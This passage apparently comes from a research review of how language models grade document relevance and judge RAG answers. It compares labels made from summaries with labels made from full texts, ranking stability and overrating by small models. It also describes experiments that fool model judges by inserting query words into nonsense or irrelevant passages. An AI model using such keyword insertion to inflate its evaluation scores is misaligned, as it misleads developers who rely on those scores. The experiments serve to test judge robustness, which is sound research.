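Three separate averages still don't show how many answers hide a mismatch. Suppose that out of 100 answers, 80 are faithful, 80 address the question, and 80 rest on a source that fits the question. The number that do well on the first two measures but rest on an unsuitable source could be from 0 to 20. To find that number, an evaluator has to combine the three scores for each answer before averaging. The TREC 2025 overview reports relevance, coverage and support in separate tables.

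Answer relevance can also penalise a system for revealing a mismatch. *The Coverage Illusion* told its judge to give 1 out of 5, the lowest score, to any answer that said the sources didn't contain the information. A system that wrote "the trial included no children" could therefore score worse than one that reported the 12-minute improvement without mentioning the nurses. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), which tested systems on scientific questions, recommends measures that reward "proper failure modes" instead.

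Measures that compare the source with the question also vary in what they can detect. *Tug-of-War within A Decade* (2026) explains that context precision rewards a system for ranking relevant passages above irrelevant ones. Context recall is the share of claims in a reference answer that the retrieved text supports. If the reference answer made two claims about children with jet lag, the nurses' trial would support neither and score 0. The tailored summary would also score 0, so omission couldn't raise the score, although bridging could. But context recall requires a reference answer, which a developer can write for a test set but not for every question users ask.

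Agreement among automatic judges can make them look more reliable than they are, because models can share the same errors. *Little Brains, Big Feats* chose three judging models partly because they agreed with the consensus of all the models it tried, and their scores were highly consistent. But when Thakur and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 405B the cases on which GPT-4o and the assessors disagreed, it mostly agreed with GPT-4o. Judging relevance seems to be especially difficult. In TREC's 2025 test of automatic relevance grades, the best systems matched the human grade on a five-point scale for only 30% to 34% of documents.

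## Relevance labels from summaries and from full documents

Search researchers increasingly use language models to grade documents for relevance, even though the best systems in TREC's 2025 test seldom gave the same grade as a person. They use these grades, or labels, to compare search systems and to train new ones. Having a model read every document in full is expensive, so some researchers give it summaries instead. If a summary hides a mismatch between the question and the document, the model may assign the wrong label, which can affect every comparison that relies on it.

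### Neutral summaries against full texts

Mohtadi, Roitero and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments*, compared labels made from summaries with labels made from full texts. They had GPT-4o write two neutral summaries of each text, without seeing the query. One was up to about 80 tokens (roughly 60 words) and the other up to about 120. They instructed it to keep names, dates and numbers exactly as written and to cover who, what, when, where and how many. Such a summary of the melatonin trial would probably mention the 60 nurses.

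GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller open model, then graded each text on NIST's four-point scale, using either a summary or the full text. The texts came from three TREC collections. DL-19 and DL-20 contain short web passages retrieved for Bing queries, and RAG-24 contains longer extracts. NIST's assessors had already graded all of these texts from the full versions.

| Collection | Who graded, and from what | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
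|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL-19 | GPT-4o, 80-token summary | 50.0% | 31.4% | 9.9% | 8.7% |
| | GPT-4o, full text | 46.6% | 33.2% | 11.1% | 9.1% |
| | Human assessors | 55.0% | 17.3% | 19.5% | 7.5% |
| DL-20 | GPT-4o, 80-token summary | 60.6% | 25.3% | 7.6% | 6.5% |
| | GPT-4o, full text | 56.7% | 28.2% | 8.4% | 6.7% |
| | Human assessors | 68.3% | 17.0% | 9.0% | 5.7% |
| RAG-24 | GPT-4o, 80-token summary | 26.1% | 52.4% | 16.3% | 5.2% |
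| | GPT-4o, full text | 21.1% | 57.1% | 18.6% | 3.2% |
| | Human assessors | 37.3% | 31.1% | 23.0% | 8.6% |

GPT-4o gave fewer zeros than the assessors did when it labeled full texts. It gave more zeros when it labeled summaries than when it labeled full texts, which closed between 31% and 40% of the gap with the assessors. Most of this increase was matched by a drop in grade 1 labels. The results with 120-token summaries were almost the same.

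Yet agreement with the assessors on individual texts barely changed. Weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.583 with 80-token summaries and 0.582 with full texts on DL-19. The corresponding values were 0.561 and 0.560 on DL-20, and 0.493 for both on RAG-24.

Llama's labels were unstable. On DL-20, it labeled 30% of texts zero (off topic) when given 80-token summaries, 63% with 120-token summaries and 54% with the full text. Adding 40 tokens to a summary should not double that share, so Llama's results are weak evidence about summaries.

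### Stricter, but no better at telling texts apart

The hypothesis predicts the rise in zeros if neutral summaries expose weak sources that look better in full. But zeros would also rise if the summaries left out the one relevant passage in a text about something else, like the page on children in the report on airline passengers.

A rough check is possible because Mohtadi and colleagues also calculated agreement with grades 1 to 3 counted as relevant and grade 0 as not relevant. Combined with the shares in the table above, those scores imply the following rates for GPT-4o.

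| Collection | Text read | Relevant texts accepted | Non-relevant texts accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL-19 | 80-token summary | 79% | 26% | 1.45 |
| | Full text | 82% | 30% | 1.46 |
| DL-20 | 80-token summary | 75% | 23% | 1.42 |
| | Full text | 79% | 27% | 1.45 |
| RAG-24 | 80-token summary | 88% | 51% | 1.15 |
| | Full text | 92% | 56% | 1.27 |

So the summaries made GPT-4o stricter without making it better at separating relevant from irrelevant texts. For every 100 texts in DL-19 or DL-20, they removed two or three false positives but also lost one or two relevant texts. In RAG-24, they removed about two false positives and lost about three relevant texts. Separation fell most in RAG-24, the only collection where the summaries were much shorter than the originals. This fits the idea that the summaries left out relevant remarks.

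In the other two collections, summaries had little to leave out. GPT-4o read 3.2 million tokens, including the instructions, to grade DL-19 from full texts and 3.1 million to grade it from 80-token summaries. Something other than lost content may therefore explain part of the shift.

Length is one possible explanation. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash shortened passages and checked that each version kept the original meaning. Four small open models still gave the shortened versions lower grades. Rewording may also have a slight effect. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025), one Gemini model rewrote passages without seeing the query, and another graded both versions. The rewritten passages received low grades slightly more often.

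The yes-or-no figures also test the less important boundary. A summary that hides a mismatch would typically raise a grade from 1 (on topic, no answer) to 2 or 3, and Mohtadi and colleagues don't report agreement at the boundary between 1 and 2. GPT-4o gave a 2 or 3 about as often from summaries as from full texts: 18.6% and 20.2% of texts on DL-19, 14.1% and 15.1% on DL-20, and 21.5% and 21.8% on RAG-24. The assessors gave those grades to 27.0%, 14.7% and 31.6% respectively, so GPT-4o was not lenient about whether a text contained an answer, although it was lenient about whether a text was on topic.

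### Why rankings of search systems can survive bad labels

Mohtadi and colleagues also used the labels to rank the 37 search systems entered in the 2019 competition and the 59 entered in 2020. For 2019, Kendall's tau between the rankings based on GPT-4o's labels and on the assessors' labels was 0.92 with 80-token summaries and 0.89 with full texts. For 2020, it was 0.94 with both. Agreement was generally lower on a measure that gives the leading systems more weight, at 0.85 with summaries and 0.89 with full texts for 2019, and 0.70 and 0.79 for 2020.

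The case for summaries rests on these rankings and on their lower cost. Mohtadi and colleagues estimate that grading all 108,479 pairs of queries and texts in the full RAG-24 release would cost about $102 with full texts and $23 with 80-token summaries.

A ranking of search systems can be right even when many of the labels are wrong, because errors that affect every system about equally cancel out. A wrong label can still mislead someone deciding whether to rely on one source. Some measures of search quality are also more sensitive to lenient labels than others. *NormasTCU* (2026), which describes a specialised Brazilian Portuguese collection, found that model labels were adequate for ranking systems by NDCG@10 but not by precision or recall in the top ten results.

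Errors that favour one kind of system don't cancel out either. Balog and colleagues compared rankers built on language models with an ideal ordering of the same results, which they constructed from human labels. On DL-19, those labels gave the ideal ordering a score of 0.892 and the best model-based ranker 0.747. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, the ideal ordering scored 0.864 and the model-based ranker 0.947. The ideal ordering was bound to come first under the human labels, but a model judge could still easily overrate a search system that uses a similar model to pick or summarise its results.

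### What a tailored summary might do to a model judge

Mohtadi and colleagues didn't test query-tailored summaries, so we can't tell from their results whether tailoring would have made the labels worse. Experiments that add query words to unsuitable texts give some reason to expect that it would.

In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2024) first had nine models grade 4,222 real passages, using three prompts. Only grades 2 and 3 counted as relevant, and human assessors had given those grades to 33% of the passages. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 labelled 53% of the passages relevant, and 56% of those labels were correct. Its non-relevant labels were correct 92% of the time. GPT-4o labelled 32% relevant, and 69% of those labels were correct.

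GPT-4 had lower precision than GPT-4o mostly because it was more lenient. The figures imply that GPT-4 accepted about 90% of the relevant passages and 35% of the others, while GPT-4o accepted about 67% and 15%. These rates give a d′ (a measure of how well a model separates relevant passages from the others) of about 1.7 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for GPT-4o.

The passages that GPT-4 wrongly accepted contained 80% of the query words on average, and those it correctly rejected contained 69%. To test whether the words themselves caused the errors, Alaofi and colleagues built passages that could not be relevant:

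1. They strung together 100 random words to make a nonsense passage for each of 53 queries. They also took real passages that both the assessors and the model had graded 0.
2. They inserted the query at a random point, either whole or as scattered words.
3. The model graded the altered passage, which should still have received a 0.

With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 gave the top grade to about 26% of the nonsense passages that contained the whole query. The other two prompts reduced the problem. GPT-4o handled the nonsense passages well, but all the models made more errors with real passages. Those errors were usually smaller, and GPT-4 mostly gave a grade of 1.

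A query-tailored summary of a weak source is more like the real passages than the nonsense ones, because it is coherent and probably on topic. In the melatonin example, the introduction's remark about parents and the bridged claim about children each put nearly all the query's words in one sentence. It is unclear whether concentrating the words this way leads to more labeling errors. Alaofi and colleagues also inserted queries into nonsense passages of 200 and 400 words and found no consistent effect of length, except that GPT-4 made more errors with the longer ones.

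### How often small models overrate passages

Yu and colleagues measured overrating on DL-19 and DL-20. A model overrates a passage when it gives a higher grade than the human assessors did. In each cell below, the first figure is for DL-19 and the second for DL-20.

| Model | Overrated, four grades | Underrated, four grades | Overrated, yes or no | Underrated, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 62%, 67% | 8%, 5% | 38%, 45% | 4%, 2% |
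| Llama 3.2 3B | 50%, 51% | 12%, 8% | 19%, 19% | 11%, 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 54%, 55% | 10%, 7% | 22%, 22% | 7%, 4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 47%, 45% | 10%, 7% | 21%, 23% | 6%, 3% |

Part of the imbalance arises because the assessors graded more than half of these passages 0, and a model can't grade a passage lower than that. Most of the errors were small, typically a 1 or a 2 where the assessors had given a 0. But the models' confidence was almost as high for wrong labels as for correct ones, so a developer couldn't use it to find the wrong ones.

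The models did better at comparing passages than at grading them. Yu and colleagues asked the models which of two passages was better, then asked again with the order reversed. The two answers conflicted for 24% to 45% of pairs, but the models chose the worse passage both times for only 4% to 10%.

Yu and colleagues then separated the effect of query words from the effect of meaning. They put one extra sentence at the start of passages that people and models had both graded 0. For the query "do goldfish grow", the sentence was one of these:

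- an answer without the query words, stating that "these orange cyprinids" keep getting bigger throughout their lives;
- a pointless sentence noting that the terms "goldfish" and "grow" appear together;
- the query itself.

The sentence that answered the query usually got a grade of only 1 or 2. The pointless sentence raised some models' grades, although Qwen still mostly gave 0. The bare query raised grades the most, and Gemma gave the top grade to most passages containing it. Mistral and Qwen were fairly resistant.

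So a summary's wording can lead a model judge to grade a document too high or too low. For example, a small model might grade a suitable trial too low because the trial's neutral summary gave the patients' ages instead of calling them children.

These experiments test the effect of adding words, which corresponds to selection and bridging, but not the effect of omission. The tailored melatonin summary that leaves out the nurses contains only one of the query's main terms, and neither study shows whether a model would assume that the patients were children.

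### Newer models

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and no follow-up seems to have repeated the comparison of summaries and full texts with current models. The closest study is *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (Mohtadi, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2026), but it used only 80-token neutral summaries and six models from the same generation. It also ranked the systems that entered the RAG-24 competition, and GPT-4o's ranking was nearly the same as the assessors' (Kendall's tau 0.90).

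In the main experiment, the models were told to judge as a particular kind of person. On RAG-24, telling GPT-4o to value evidence and penalise unsupported claims lowered its agreement with the assessors by 0.12 on average. A general instruction to be demanding may therefore make labels worse, at least when the judge can look for evidence only in a 60-word summary.

More specific instructions seem to help. In *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments*, Keller, Fröbe and colleagues (2026) used four newer open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Given only the query, the models labelled 71% of the passages in DL-19 and 63% of those in DL-20 as at least on topic, compared with 44% and 32% for the assessors. Keller and colleagues then had models write descriptions of what the searcher wanted and what would make a document relevant or not. With those descriptions,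 the shares fell to 60% and 51%, and the four models agreed with each other more often. For the melatonin question, such a description could exclude trials in adults.

Benescu and de Jong (2026), in *Why Large Language Models can Secretly Outperform Embedding Similarity in Information Retrieval*, argue that some apparent overrating is human error. They had GPT-5.1 grade the DL-19 passages. Its average grade was 1.03, or 1.23 when it reasoned before answering, while the human assessors' average was 0.79. In 94 cases the reasoning version gave a 3 and the assessors gave a 0. Benescu and de Jong reviewed these cases and concluded that the model was right in 89 of them. One passage explained that a McDouble has one slice of cheese and a double cheeseburger has two, which answers the query about how they differ.

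Some of the other 89 are less convincing. For "do goldfish grow", the extract in the paper gives the length of "average ones" but doesn't name the fish. If the full passage doesn't name it either, GPT-5.1 must have taken the subject from the query, just as a reader of the melatonin summary might assume that the patients were children. Benescu and de Jong recommend that trained annotators recheck such cases. The 94 cases account for only about 7% of the gap between the two averages. Much of the remaining gap comes from passages that the assessors graded 0 and the model graded 1.

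### People checking facts from tailored summaries

Roitero, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking*, compared tailored summaries with full texts, but asked people to judge whether statements were true rather than whether documents were relevant. They took 120 statements from PolitiFact, a US fact-checking site, and found web pages about each one. Llama 3 8B summarised every page using a prompt that included the statement and an instruction to focus on related points.

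Two groups of 100 paid workers rated the statements on PolitiFact's six-level scale, from "Pants on Fire" to "True". Both groups saw a list of titles and snippets. Clicking on a result showed one group the full page and the other group the summary.

| | Full pages | Tailored summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings that matched PolitiFact's | 31% | 31% |
| Average error, in levels | 1.27 | 1.30 |
| Statements rated too true (of 600 ratings) | 237 | 232 |
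| Total working time for 600 ratings | 23.7 hours | 20.5 hours |

Accuracy was the same, and the small difference in average error was not statistically significant. Workers with summaries could make about 15% more ratings in the same time. (The paper's conclusion puts this at "nearly double", which contradicts its own table.)

The summaries probably didn't often make weak evidence look like confirmation, because workers didn't rate more statements as truer than they were. But accuracy was low in both groups, and guessing alone would match PolitiFact about 17% of the time. Roughly 85% of workers in each group also opened only one result per statement, so many ratings may have depended on the snippets and on workers' existing beliefs.

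Workers who read summaries agreed with each other more but were no more accurate. Roitero and colleagues suggest that shorter evidence leaves less room for different interpretations. The higher agreement could also mean that workers missed the same details. Testing this would require grading how relevant each page is to its statement, then checking whether shared errors cluster on pages that are only weakly relevant.
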